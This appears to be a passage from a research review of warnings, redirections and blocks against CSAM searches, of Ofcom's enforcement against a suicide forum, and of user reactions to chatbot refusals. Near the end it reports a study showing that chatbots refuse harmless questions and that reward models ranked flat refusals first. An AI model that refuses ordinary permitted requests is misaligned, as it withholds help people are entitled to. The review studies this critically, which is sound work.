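Part of the fall that Steel measured may reflect fear, because someone who searches for CSAM risks arrest and the loss of their job or family. A suicidal person in Britain or the United States commits no crime by searching, and frightening them could make them less willing to ask for help. There is therefore no reason to expect a block on suicide searches to produce as large a fall.

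CSAM is also easier to identify than harmful pages about suicide. Software can compare an image with a database of known illegal ones, and Ofcom's existing search code, which its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026) would change, already includes removing listed CSAM addresses from results. Harmful pages about suicide can't be listed in the same way, because the same account of an attempt might encourage one reader and persuade another to seek treatment. The coders in Ofcom's study often disagreed at first about suicide-related links.

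The most important difference between searches for CSAM and searches about suicide is who gets hurt. Each viewing of CSAM harms the child in it again, so blocking a search prevents that harm unless the searcher finds the material elsewhere. It also withholds nothing the searcher had a right to see. Someone who searches about suicide may be the person in danger, and blocking could increase that danger if it removes access to support along with the harmful pages.

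The Instagram case is closer to suicide in this respect, because many of the people using restricted tags were ill themselves. A help message that appears only for recognised tags will not reach someone who has switched to an altered one. If the most distressed people are the most likely to switch, as the posts about self-harm and suicidal thoughts suggest, a block could leave the service with fewer chances to help them.

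## What searchers are shown when a search is blocked

A search engine that withholds results still has to show the searcher something. Hunn, Watters and colleagues, in *How to implement online warnings*, divide the messages that services use against CSAM into two types. Deterrent messages tell people that the material is illegal, and referral messages direct them to therapy. Google introduced warnings alongside its blocks in 2013, so nobody could separate the effects of the two. Later studies on Google and on Ahmia, a smaller search engine, come closer to measuring what redirection adds to a block, because both companies kept blocking CSAM and changed only the message.

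### Google's switch from reporting to help

In March 2024, Google invited ten outside practitioners and researchers to help redesign the notice it shows above the results of CSAM-related searches. Until February 2025, the notice mainly gave instructions for reporting illegal material. The new version still warns that CSAM is illegal and has serious consequences, but it lists confidential help for the searcher first, then support for victims, then reporting.

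Google began showing the new notice in eleven countries on 12 February 2025, and Umbach and colleagues analysed nine of them. They left out South Korea, where Google had found no organisation to offer therapy, and the United Kingdom, where the old notice already had a help button. They compared the nine with Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, where Google also filtered CSAM from the results but showed no notice during the study.

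The researchers took a random sample of search sessions from mid-January to 20 May, about 697,000 from the nine countries and 372,000 from the other five. After the change, the reissue rate fell by 3.8 percentage points relative to the comparison countries (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0). This is the effect of replacing the old notice with the new one, in addition to any effect the old notice already had.

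The paper does not state the reissue rate before the change, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. If half of all sessions had included a second search, a fall of 3.8 percentage points would mean about one in 13 of those sessions no longer did. If only a fifth had included one, the same fall would mean about one in five no longer did.

A statistical test found no sign that the two groups of countries had been on different trends before the launch (P = .33), but it could easily have missed a difference because it had only about three weeks of earlier data. The estimated fall also depended on which countries were included, growing to 5.6 points when the researchers dropped Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

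As a further check, Umbach and colleagues wanted to compare people in the same country whose languages had and had not received the new notice, such as English and Spanish speakers in the United States. This would have been a valuable test because both groups live under the same laws and see much of the same national news. But their reissue rates were already changing differently before the launch, so the researchers had to abandon the comparison. The main result could still be right, but the failed check shows that reissue rates can diverge between groups of searchers for reasons unrelated to the notice.

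News events also affected the data from the fifth and sixth weeks after the launch. Around the time of the arrest in Denmark, Austrian police acted against a group who called themselves "pedo-hunters" and attacked gay men. These stories probably prompted one-off searches, which would have lowered the reissue rate in the comparison countries and hidden part of the notice's effect.

This disturbance weakened Google's result, but a similar story in the United States or Germany would have exaggerated it. The researchers looked for an explanation after seeing an odd pattern in the data, and they do not report checking the news in the nine treated countries in the same way.

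Google employees led the study and make up three of its 14 authors. Another author works for the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, the British charity that runs Stop It Now, one of the services the notice recommends. Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis because Google treats the data as commercially sensitive. The paper does acknowledge its weaknesses, including the failed check, and recommends that companies test future notices in randomised trials. Google could have run such a trial, since it decides which notice each person sees.

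### How position and wording affect clicks

Across the nine countries, 0.73% of sessions included a click on a link to a help service, far below the click-through rates of most of the suicide-support advertisements described earlier. The true figure is probably a little higher, because the paper appears to divide the clicks by all the sessions in its sample, including those from the 26 days before the launch, when there were no help buttons. If sessions were spread evenly over the period, the rate after the launch was about 0.9%. Neither figure includes calls that people dialled themselves.

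In the United Kingdom, where the old notice already had a help button, the share of sessions with a click rose from 0.5% in the month before the change to 1.7% in the month after. There was no comparison group, but the helplines' own records also show immediate increases of about 33 visitors a day to the British service, six each to the Australian and Canadian services, and one to the Irish service. The German service gained about 58 visitors a day, but that estimate is very uncertain and may partly reflect the service's own advertising.

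An earlier accident had shown how much the link mattered. *The power of warnings to prevent online child sexual abuse* (Smith, Frost and Fisher, 2026) reports that about 200 people a week were reaching Stop It Now from Google's British notice until the number suddenly fell to zero during the COVID-19 pandemic. Google had mistakenly removed the link when it simplified the wording. After it restored the link in autumn 2020, visits resumed immediately, at times at double the earlier rate.

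Less drastic changes also had an effect. A notice that Google introduced in Ireland in 2024 placed the offer of help behind several layers, and very few people clicked through until the 2025 redesign moved it to the top. Microsoft moved Bing's British warning from the bottom of the results page to the top, then named Stop It Now explicitly and added the word "confidential". The click-through rate rose by 47% overall. Smith and colleagues had no control groups, and they work for the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, which advised on these changes. But visits stopped when a link disappeared and resumed when it returned, which is strong evidence even without a control group.

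Warnings can become less effective over time. The foundation's busiest warning appears on Mega, an encrypted file-storage service, when someone tries to open a link that Mega has disabled after a report of CSAM. Between 1% and 2% of people click through to Stop It Now, and the rate has fallen since the warning began in May 2024. Smith and colleagues suspect that people who see the same warning repeatedly stop noticing it, and they recommend updating the text. The rate could also have fallen because the people most willing to accept help clicked early on.

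### Nine messages on a dark-web search engine

The largest test of wording took place on Ahmia, a search engine for sites on Tor, a network that hides its users' identities. Ahmia blocks searches that contain any of 1,281 terms and shows a warning page instead of results. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) covers 140 days in 2025, when people made almost 20 million searches and Ahmia blocked just over 3 million.

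For the first 70 days, everyone saw the existing warning. For the next 70, Ahmia used nine new messages that linked to ReDirection, an anonymous self-help programme. One was a neutral description of the programme. The other eight covered four themes, each in a negative and a positive version:

- the law and the personal consequences of breaking it
- the harm done to children
- the person's ability to take control and get help
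- the distress that searching for CSAM can cause the searcher

Ahmia rotated nine messages, showing everyone the same one for a day at a time. On every tenth day it instead chose a message at random for each blocked search. The seven randomised days provide the best evidence, because the news, the day of the week and the mix of searchers were the same for all nine messages.

On the randomised days, the neutral message had a click-through rate of 12.2%, and all eight others had higher rates. The negative message about harm, which said that searching for and viewing sexual images of children adds to the harm they suffer, had the highest. Its odds ratio of 1.76 implies that nearly 20% of the people who saw it clicked. The least effective of the eight, with an odds ratio of 1.12, would have had a rate of about 13%. Messages about distress had the lowest rates among the eight, and whether a message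 was positive or negative made little difference.

The overall click-through rate rose from 8.73% before the campaign to 15.67% during it. Better wording explains only part of that increase, because Ahmia had also replaced a stack of separate panels with a single page centred on the programme. The neutral message had no persuasive text, yet its rate was 3.4 points above the rate before the campaign, about half of the total rise. The new layout may account for more than half, because the old warning was more persuasive than the neutral message. It had asked people whether they were struggling and promised a free and secure programme.

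The new messages did not detectably reduce searches for CSAM. According to the published totals, Ahmia blocked 15.8% of all searches both before and during the campaign. Adjusted for trends, the estimated odds ratio for the launch was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.13). That interval is compatible with a fall in the blocked share to about 12% or a rise to about 18%.

The study was also poorly suited to detecting an effect on searches. Ahmia does not track individuals, so researchers could count each day's searches but could not calculate a reissue rate. If a message persuaded someone on Monday to stop, the benefit would appear in the totals for Tuesday and Wednesday, when Ahmia was showing other messages. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also suggest that there was less room for a further fall, because these searches had already fallen by 57.7% between 2017 and 2024.

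Because users aren't tracked, one person could account for many of the 386,000 clicks. Ahmia also blocks general sexual terms, on the grounds that people who use them on Tor are often looking for CSAM, so some of those who clicked may have wanted legal pornography.

About one warning in six on Ahmia led to a click during the campaign, compared with fewer than one session in 100 on Google. The searchers differ, and the rates are measured per warning on Ahmia and per session on Google, but page design may explain much of the gap. Google shows its notice with a list of filtered results, whereas Ahmia's warning page has little else to click on. If page design has the same effect on suicide searches, an empty page with a helpline, like Instagram's, might lead more people to click than a box above ordinary results, but no study has tested this.

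### The 82% figure from Pornhub

In February 2021 the pornography site Pornhub began showing British users a warning instead of results when they searched for terms associated with CSAM. In March 2022 Pornhub added reThink, a chatbot that gave scripted replies and directed people to Stop It Now. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) found that almost 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning did so only once.

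The Internet Watch Foundation, which had developed the chatbot, counted these sessions as people in *Pioneering chatbot reduces searches for illegal sexual images of children* (2024), announcing that 82% of users "did not appear to search again for sexual images of children". Ó Ciardha and colleagues later described the result as 82% of 2.8 million users. The 82% comes from 1.78 million of 2.18 million sessions, and the evaluators warn that many of these sessions belonged to the same people.

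Pornhub defined a session by a cookie, a small file stored in the browser. A session could last for weeks, but it ended if the person deleted the cookie, changed device or closed a private window. Someone who made one CSAM search in a new private window every night for a week would therefore appear as seven sessions with one warning each, and all seven would count towards the 82%.

The figure also doesn't show how much the warning achieved, because Pornhub supplied no data from before the warning was introduced. If 80% of sessions already contained only one such search, the warning made almost no difference, whereas a rise from 40% would be a very large effect.

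A high share of people would probably not repeat a triggering search even without a warning. Sessions with a single warning contained about 25 searches on average, so most searches in them did not trigger it. Some of the triggering terms were ambiguous, and a person who used one innocently and never repeated it would count as a success. A list of terms that produces more false positives therefore makes the warning appear more effective.

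Scanlan and colleagues had other evidence that the warning and chatbot reduced searches. The share of all British searches on Pornhub that triggered a warning fell over the two years of data and also changed with the chatbot. It was 0.101% in July 2021, when there was only a warning, 0.080% in July 2022, when the chatbot was running, and 0.088% in July 2023, when Pornhub had switched the chatbot off for a month.

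One would expect this pattern if the chatbot helped, but the three months were a year apart and Pornhub had rewritten the warning twice in the spring of 2023. The company also keeps changing its list of banned terms, which can raise or lower the share even if behaviour stays the same. When the chatbot returned that August, the share was not detectably different from the share with the warning alone, although there was only a month of data.

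Few people accepted the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the Stop It Now website (about one for every 5,700 appearances) and about 68 calls or chats. Requests for information declined faster than the searches that triggered the chatbot, especially after the first three months. The helpline's hours probably limited calls, because the chatbot was busiest at 10 p.m. and the helpline closed at 9 p.m. or earlier.

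The helpline's notes on these calls and chats are a rare record of how people react to being redirected. Some wanted to change their behaviour and contacted the service several times. Others panicked, afraid they were on a watch list or would go to prison. A third group treated the helpline as technical support and became angry when staff could not remove the warning. In the conversations the evaluators examined, people who typed to the chatbot instead of using its buttons received a poor answer about half the time.

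Scanlan and colleagues suggest adding a service such as Samaritans to the warning page, because some people who wrote to the chatbot seemed to need help with depression or suicidal thoughts. A warning can reach people facing a different danger from the one it was written for, and a frightening warning could make their distress worse.

### Trials on decoy websites

Randomised trials can provide the comparison that the Pornhub evaluation lacked. Jeremy Prichard, a law professor at the University of Tasmania, has led three using a honeypot, a decoy website where researchers watch what visitors do. The team created a real fitness site for young men and placed fake advertisements for pornography on it. For legal and ethical reasons they could not offer anything that looked like CSAM, so in two of the trials the advertisements were for "barely legal" pornography, which features adults who look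 younger.

Men who clicked on an advertisement, not knowing they were in a study, went either straight to the fake site's entry page or to a warning first. *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (2022) reports that in the first trial, 27% of those who saw no warning turned back, compared with between 38% and 52% of those who saw one of four warnings. Warnings that the police could trace visitors or that the material might be illegal worked best.

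In the second trial, reported in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) advertised free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. The warning said that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime.

| Group | Clicked on the advertisement | Reached the entry page | Clicked "enter" |
|---|---|---|---|
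| No warning | 102 | 96 (94%) | 61 (60%) |
| Text warning | 177 | 98 (55%) | 76 (43%) |
| Text warning with animation | 249 | 117 (47%) | 94 (38%) |

The table shows that the effect arose at the warning, where about half of the men who saw one left. Those who continued to the entry page were more likely to click "enter" than the men who had seen no warning (about 79% against 64%), presumably because the less determined had already left.

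The warning also covered the whole screen and required a click to dismiss, so it interrupted people as well as informing them. None of the trials included a blank or neutral screen, which would have separated the two effects. In the first trial, the strongest warning outperformed no warning by 25 percentage points. If the weakest warning worked only by interrupting people, interruption would account for 11 of those points, which is a rough limit on its effect.

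CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database of crime-prevention programmes, reviewed the first two trials and gave the warnings its top rating, "Effective", which means that a programme is likely to achieve its intended outcome. CrimeSolutions describes that outcome as deterring people from accessing child sexual exploitation material, but the trials measured whether young Australian men clicked "enter" on a site that claimed to offer something else. Someone curious about legal pornography has little reason to persist after a warning, whereas a person who already seeks out CSAM knows that it is illegal.

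The trials also differ from the search-engine studies because the men could ignore the warning and go on to what they thought was the site. The trials therefore measured the effect of friction and a message without a block. Google, Ahmia and Pornhub withheld the material whatever the person did next. A warning that halves the number of people who continue to an accessible site may add much less when the material is already blocked.

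### Deterrent or therapeutic wording

The third trial compared threats with offers of help. In *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (2024), Prichard, Wortley and colleagues assigned 474 men to a deterrent warning with an image, a therapeutic warning with or without an image, or no warning. About three quarters of the men who saw no warning tried to enter the site. The published odds ratios imply rates of about 35% after the deterrent warning, 40% after the therapeutic warning without an image and 47% after the therapeutic warning with an image.

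All three warnings clearly worked better than none, but the ranking among them is uncertain. With about 120 men in each group, a gap of five points could easily be due to chance. The 12-point gap between the two warnings with images was borderline statistically significant. An offer of therapy may therefore deter people nearly as well as a threat, without the same risk of frightening someone already in distress.

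Whether a message deters people is a separate question from whether it leads them to seek help. Safe Online (2026), a fund that supports research on child protection, notes that most existing evidence is about stopping a search in the moment, not about getting people to professional help. Umbach and colleagues describe a survey in which people ranked possible messages. Respondents thought messages about the law and about harm would best deter searches, and messages offering relief from distress and confidence in one's ability to change would best encourage people to seek help.

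On Ahmia, by contrast, the message about harm to children produced the most clicks on the self-help programme, and messages about distress produced the fewest of the eight. Ó Ciardha and colleagues suggest that a blunt message may work by breaking a person's concentration on the search. The ranking may not hold on other services, because threats of being traced might be less effective on Tor, whose users know they are hard to identify.

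Google's results cannot separate the effect of warnings about consequences from that of offers of help, because its new notice combined the two. Ten other countries received new wording without links to therapy on 24 February 2025. This might have isolated the effect of the wording, but the researchers could not find a suitable comparison group for those countries.

Fewer kinds of warning message are suitable for searches about suicide. Threats of arrest are out of the question, and a message about harm to other people could deepen the guilt of someone who already feels like a burden. The findings on layout should apply more readily, since a person in crisis also needs to see the offer of help and reach it in one step.

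### After the person leaves

Someone who leaves a search engine may keep searching elsewhere. Umbach and colleagues point out that a person who gives up after seeing Google's notice looks the same in the data as one who leaves to open a Tor browser. Scanlan and colleagues make a similar point about Pornhub, where someone might take the warning to mean only that the site did not have what they wanted.

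This gap matters more because the material is already blocked. If Google's filters work, a second search there also finds nothing illegal and does little direct harm. Preventing that search is useful mainly as a sign that the person has lost interest. A search on a service without filters can succeed, so h could be far above 1 in the formula for harm averted. If one CSAM search in 100 succeeded on Google and one in ten succeeded elsewhere, the benefit of stopping searches on Google would disappear if more than a tenth of them moved.

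That calculation may underrate the notice, because people who keep searching on Google and find nothing may also go elsewhere. The notice should be judged by how much it changes the number of people who go elsewhere. A message that persuades some people to stop searching would reduce that number, and one that only tells them Google is the wrong place to look would increase it, but the reissue rate would fall in both cases.

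Some displacement is harmless. Most people who saw the warning on Pornhub stayed on the site and watched legal videos, including those whose first action was a search that triggered it. For them h is close to zero, though the records do not show whether they also looked for CSAM on another site that evening.

The studies also follow people only briefly. Umbach and colleagues examined single sessions, which last a day at most, so a person who returned the next morning counted as a new case. The decoy trials ended with one click. Smith and colleagues describe 81% of the visitors who reached Stop It Now from warnings as engaged, but their definition requires little more than staying over ten seconds and taking an action such as scrolling.

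The only evidence about what people did after seeing a warning is self-reported. Protect Children, a Finnish organisation that took part in the Ahmia study, published a companion to it, *Preventive Pathways* (2026), which surveyed more than 6,000 people who were searching for CSAM. Of those who had seen a warning before, 17% said they had clicked for help or information, and three quarters said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it.

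The second figure is hard to interpret because it combines reflection with change, and a person can reflect and carry on. The sample is also skewed against warnings, because anyone whom a warning had permanently stopped from searching could not take part. A better study would assign warnings at random and invite people to an anonymous follow-up some weeks later, through a link that worked whether or not they searched again. Many would not reply, but the researchers could still compare the answers of people who had seen different messages.

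## Blocking a suicide forum in the United Kingdom

When a search engine blocks a query, the pages it would have found stay online. The United Kingdom has tried to cut off access to an entire forum, based in the United States, where members encourage suicide and share instructions. The forum was the first service that Ofcom investigated under the Online Safety Act. Ofcom withholds the forum's name because of the nature of the site.

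### From the investigation to the fine

The Act's duties on illegal content took effect on 17 March 2025. They can apply to a foreign service that people in the UK can use if its content presents a material risk of significant harm to them. Intentionally encouraging or assisting suicide is a crime in the UK, so the forum had to assess and reduce the risk of British users seeing such content. Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025) records that the regulator opened its case on 9 April, after asking for the forum's risk assessment. The operators repeatedly replied that British rules did not apply to them.

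On 1 July 2025 the forum's operators nevertheless introduced a geoblock, which bars visitors whose internet address places them in a given country. The page shown to blocked visitors at first promoted ways around the block, but the operators removed this message after Ofcom intervened. In October Ofcom said the geoblock had made people in the UK less likely to see illegal content. It said it would keep monitoring the forum, but accepted that a service may block UK visitors instead of making its site safe for them.

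Bereaved families took this to mean that Ofcom would not act. Twenty relatives and a survivor of the forum wrote to Ofcom's chief executive on 4 November, and the Molly Rose Foundation (2025), a suicide prevention charity that works with them, published the letter. They objected to Ofcom relying on voluntary assurances from the site's owners.

On the same day, Samaritans (2025) gave Ofcom evidence that people in the UK could still open the forum directly through a mirror site. The geoblock did not cover this copy of the forum, which had a different domain name. Ofcom (2025) confirmed that the copy was available until at least 6 November and made the investigation a priority.

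In *The Ofcom Files, Part V*, the forum's lawyer, Preston Byrne (2026), gives a different reason for the change, accusing the regulator of abandoning its independence under political pressure. The mirror site was reason enough to act, but pressure may also have contributed. According to the Molly Rose Foundation's *Bereaved families and survivors slam Ofcom’s ‘inexplicable’ decision not to act*, Ofcom had known for several weeks that people in the UK were still using the forum.

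Ofcom issued a provisional finding against the forum on 27 February 2026 and fined the forum's provider £950,000 on 13 May (Ofcom, 2026). Throughout the investigation, it had found instructions for suicide on the site. Some were years old, and the provider had pinned or reposted many of them. Registered members could still log in from the UK despite the geoblock. Ofcom gave the provider ten working days to comply and began preparing to ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

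Reason (2026), an American libertarian magazine, denied that the forum was open to people in the UK. It pointed out that Britons who tried to visit the forum after the fine had posted pictures of a notice saying it was unavailable. Those pictures show that the geoblock stopped ordinary visitors, but Ofcom's finding concerned members with accounts. The operators later closed the login route, which supports that finding. Byrne also complained that investigators and charities had deliberately got round the block to collect evidence, which may still be true of some of their evidence.

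### How the geoblock ended the case

The forum did not pay the fine by the 12 June deadline. After the forum closed the login route, Ofcom announced on 20 July 2026 that it had exhausted its legal options. Ofcom can ask a court to order a block only while a provider is breaking the Act, however dangerous the site is, and an unpaid fine alone is not enough. The Act regulates a service only as it operates in the UK or affects people there. Ofcom could not identify any further change that would materially reduce British access without also affecting users in other countries.

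By blocking UK users itself, the forum had therefore removed the legal grounds for a block that its operators could not lift. Ofcom considered asking for a conditional order, which would have taken effect automatically if the forum's geoblock came down, but the Act does not provide for one.

Molly Rose Foundation's *Missed chances, lost lives* (2025) reports that the site's operators once blocked British visitors after hearing from Ofcom, then let them back in several days later. The charity also says the operators lifted geoblocks in other countries once investigations there had closed. If they reopened the site to British visitors again, Ofcom would need to show a continuing breach before it could go to court. Ofcom has promised to act quickly, but its first investigation took 13 months to result in a fine.

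### What each layer of blocking stops

| Layer | Who controls it | Whom it stops | Who may still have access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forum's geoblock | The forum's operators | Visitors whose internet address places them in the UK | Visitors who appear to be elsewhere, and a very small number of existing members |
| Court-ordered block (not obtained) | Internet providers, under a court order | Customers of those providers, even if the geoblock comes down | People whose connections the order does not cover, and users of any mirror site outside the order |
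| Removal from search results | Search engines | People who would have found the forum by searching | People who know its address or follow a link from elsewhere |
| Content filters | Internet providers and their customers | People whose connection has a filter that includes the forum | People without such a filter |

If the geoblock works as Ofcom describes, a court order would stop few additional people today. Its main value would be in keeping the forum blocked if the operators lifted the geoblock. Internet providers could also show blocked visitors a helpline, instead of the page the forum's operators used to encourage people to get round the block.

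Removing the forum from search results protects a different group, people who do not yet know it exists. Google long resisted removing the whole site. Google (2023) told a coroner that it would remove individual pages if it received a valid request and found them illegal under British law. It added that its ranking systems treated suicide forums as low quality, so they would not appear high in the results, especially for general searches about suicide. But searching for the forum's name still brought it up easily in October 2025, according to the Molly Rose Foundation.

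In December 2025, Google (2025) replied to another coroner's report about a man who had used the forum before his death in 2023. Google pointed out that the report did not suggest he had found the forum through its search engine, and that the forum alone decides who can open an account. It also described its helpline notices and the stricter filtering it applies to users it knows are children. By July 2026, however, Ofcom had reported that major search engines had removed links to the forum. The removal may be one of the more useful results of the case, because it does not depend on the forum's operators.

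Ofcom also told internet providers that they can include suicide material in their content filters without breaching its guidance on net neutrality, the principle that providers should treat all traffic equally. Filters could cover mirror sites and similar forums without a separate court case for each. But a filter that blocks everything about suicide would also block support services, so the benefit depends on how carefully providers choose which sites to block.

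### The dispute over stronger powers

Samaritans called the July decision a missed opportunity and questioned whether the Act was fit for purpose. Adele Walton, whose sister Aimee died in 2022 after using the forum, argued for a public inquiry in *The Online Safety Act is supposed to make Britain’s internet a safe* (Walton, 2026). The families' group also wants criminal penalties for people who encourage suicide on the forum.

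The Molly Rose Foundation proposed a faster procedure in its 2025 report. Under it, Ofcom could order emergency changes to a site after a coroner's warning, and could ask a court for temporary blocking measures if the site did not make the changes within 28 days. The charity also wants powers to deal with operators who move a forum to a new site, forcing the regulator to start again. These proposals address the delay, but a temporary order would help against this forum only if it could stay in place after the operators introduced a geoblock.

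Free-speech critics doubt that Britain can enforce such rules at all. Spiked's *Britain’s bid to police the world’s internet* (2026) argued that fining the forum was futile because its owners and servers are in the United States, the First Amendment protects its content, and it has no British assets. So far, the article has been right about the fine. But under pressure from Ofcom, the operators introduced a geoblock, took down a mirror site and closed the login route. A court could also order British internet providers to block the site, which would not require the owners' cooperation.

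The forum is one of several services that have not paid their fines. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report of evidence that Ofcom's chief executive gave to MPs in October 2026. According to that report, companies had paid only two of the 11 fines issued under the Act since March 2025. Four of the fined sites had geoblocked the UK, and three were still running unchanged. Two bills in the US Congress would let Americans sue foreign regulators over such orders, according to Byrne, who supports them.

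Stronger powers would also affect services very unlike this forum. In the legal commentary *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Smith (2026) points out that the Act covers volunteer-run discussion boards as well as large social networks. The government had estimated that 80% of the 25,000 British providers covered by the Act had fewer than ten employees. Smith argues that providers must be able to predict what the law requires of them, and that Ofcom's duties to consult and hear objections inevitably take time. An emergency power limited to sites whose users have died would affect fewer services, but it could still cut off a small peer-support forum after a member's death, before anyone had established whether the forum encouraged suicide.

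### Deaths before and after the geoblock

Much of the evidence of harm comes from coroners in England and Wales, who must send reports to organisations that could act to prevent similar deaths. The Molly Rose Foundation analysed 47 of these reports. It connected 27 deaths to suicide forums, most of them after this forum opened in 2018, and 32 to one method that the forum promotes. Some deaths were connected to both. Among people whose deaths were connected to forums and whose ages were known, the median age was 24, and three were 16 or younger.

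Coroners described people receiving instructions and encouragement from other members. One coroner thought a site had acted as a trigger for a man's decision to end his life. But many of those who died were already vulnerable, and 70% of the forum group had a known history of mental health difficulties. Even when a coroner's report shows that a forum played a part in a death, it usually cannot show whether the person would have lived without it.

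The widely quoted figure of 133 deaths, from an analysis by Amrita Ahluwalia of Queen Mary University of London, estimates how many people in the UK had died by this method since 2019, not how many deaths were linked to the forum. BBC News' *Bereaved families call for inquiry into government response to suicide websites* describes the method as one promoted by the site "and similar forums". Ofcom, citing the charity, later wrote that the forum itself was reportedly linked with more than 130 deaths.

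Coroners recorded that 12 of the 32 people in the charity's sample who died by this method had learned of it on a suicide forum. If the same proportion applied to the 133, that would be about 50 people. The true number could be higher, because many reports contain nothing about what the person did online. Estimates still differed widely in May 2026. Molly Rose Foundation's *Ofcom fines online suicide forum £950,000 after campaign by survivors* gave at least 164, and Rahman-Jones's *Suicide forum fined £950,000 for not blocking UK users* gave at least 50.

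The charity says people have died since the geoblock began. In November 2025 it referred to "further suspected deaths", based partly on what families had told it, but gave no number. These reports are a reason to doubt that the geoblock solved the problem, but they cannot show whether deaths became less common. The coroner's report that Google replied to in December 2025 concerned a death two years earlier, so coroners' findings about deaths in late 2025 may not appear until 2027.

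Traffic should be easier to measure, but the charity's figures are worldwide totals and do not show how many British visits the geoblock stopped. The charity reports that the forum had more than 58,000 members and ten million page views a month in September 2025, two months after the geoblock began. Ofcom states that the "vast majority" of British users can no longer reach the forum, but does not say where they went instead.

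As with regional advertising campaigns, chance variation in the number of deaths could hide a benefit. If about 25 people a year die by this method in the UK, a fall of less than about 40% could go unnoticed in a single year. Other measures to restrict the method could also reduce deaths, so researchers would need to compare deaths among forum users with deaths among people who had learned of the method elsewhere.

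### Where blocked users might go

The forum's founders set it up in March 2018 after Reddit, a large discussion site, banned an earlier community. Of the coroners' reports that the Molly Rose Foundation examined, only one from the previous six years raised concerns about suicide forums, compared with at least 29 from 2019 onwards. Part of the increase may have other causes, since coroners may have become more alert to the problem and the method became better known. Still, Reddit's ban shows how removing a community from a moderated service can help to create a more dangerous one.

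Other bans have had mixed results. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed two Reddit communities, one of Donald Trump's supporters and one of incels, that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both became less active and attracted fewer newcomers, but signs of toxicity and radicalisation increased among the Trump supporters who moved. In the formula for harm averted, these findings suggest that s is well below 1 after a ban, but h can exceed 1 for those who move.

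Unlike a ban, a national geoblock leaves the original community in place. British members lose access individually, while members elsewhere have no reason to build a replacement. This makes the community less likely to move together to another site, but anyone who gets past the block finds the forum as active as before.

Keeping new people out would probably prevent more harm over time than removing the remaining members. In research cited by the Molly Rose Foundation, Sartori and colleagues found that most new members were active only in their first few weeks, and that their first posts were usually about suicide and methods. If British members behaved in the same way, many of those who could still log in after July 2025 would soon have stopped posting anyway. But someone who stops posting may still be reading, or may have died.

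Some people also go to such forums for company. A survivor quoted by the charity described a place where people talked about suicide but also received encouragement from other users and suggestions for acting on their thoughts. An unavailable page does not help visitors find support. Those who mainly want to talk might accept a moderated peer-support forum instead, but a person looking for instructions might search for another source.

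This forum is so dangerous that most alternatives are probably less harmful, so h is probably below 1. If half of the blocked activity moved to places half as harmful, the block would avert three quarters of the harm. The worst outcome would be a move to a successor with the same instructions and more determined members. Other people may ask a chatbot instead, and h will then depend on how it responds.

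## How people react to refusals and redirections from chatbots

Because a chatbot writes its own answers instead of ranking pages that other people wrote, it can respond in more ways than a search engine can. For example, it can explain why it won't help, or give only the harmless part of an answer. How it responds could affect whether people trust it and whether they take the same question elsewhere.

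*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five types of response. The table gives made-up replies to one of the paper's questions, "How can I check someone's academic achievements?"

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Refusal with reasons | "I can't help with that, because academic records are private." |
| Redirection | "I can't explain how to check another person's record, but I can explain how to request your own." |
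| Partial compliance | "Universities keep records of their graduates, and employers often check them." |
| Full compliance | "Ask the person for a transcript, or get their permission and ask the university to confirm the degree." |

Partial compliance usually means giving the safe part of an answer and leaving out the dangerous part. Zheng and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a deliberately vague reply that does not mention that anything is missing.

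### Ratings of the five responses

The study recruited 480 people in the United States, who each rated eight exchanges. The 20 questions touched on dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. Before each exchange, participants read a motive to adopt. Someone asking about academic records, for example, might be an employer checking a candidate or a person trying to break into a university's database. They then saw a prewritten reply and rated it on seven-point scales. The published coefficients imply these averages:

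| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency | Willingness to keep using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with reasons | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 | 3.30 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 | 3.24 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 | 2.51 |

Compared with a full answer, partial compliance lowered satisfaction by 1.41 points and a flat refusal lowered it by 3.45. Explaining a refusal made it seem more transparent, but people were still dissatisfied with it.

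The study's questions included how vaccines work and the benefits of a balanced diet, and none was about suicide. Most people would be annoyed if a chatbot refused to discuss a balanced diet, whatever motive a researcher had given them. The ratings are therefore better evidence of how people react to unnecessary refusals than to justified ones.

The assigned motive explained no more than 2.3% of the variation in any rating. Zheng and colleagues conclude that designers should focus on wording refusals well instead of detecting intent. But participants were playing a role, and the study measured their reactions to an answer, not the harm it could do. A full answer might also please someone who really was planning a crime, but that wouldn't justify giving it.

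The paper also reports that people with a malicious motive reacted worse to refusals than people with a benign one, but the regression behind this finding cannot support it. One of its terms records whether the chatbot refused the right people, which the motive and the type of reply already determine, so the regression cannot separate their effects. The averages it implies are not affected by this problem, and they suggest the opposite. Satisfaction with a flat refusal was about 2.4 among people with a malicious motive and 1.7 among those with a benign one. Satisfaction with partial compliance was about 4.1 in both groups.

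### How models responded

Zheng and colleagues also tested nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. The models used partial compliance less often than the other kinds of refusal. Reward models may be one reason. They score a chatbot's answers during training, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. The six reward models in the study often ranked partial compliance last, and several ranked flat refusals first when the user's motive was malicious.

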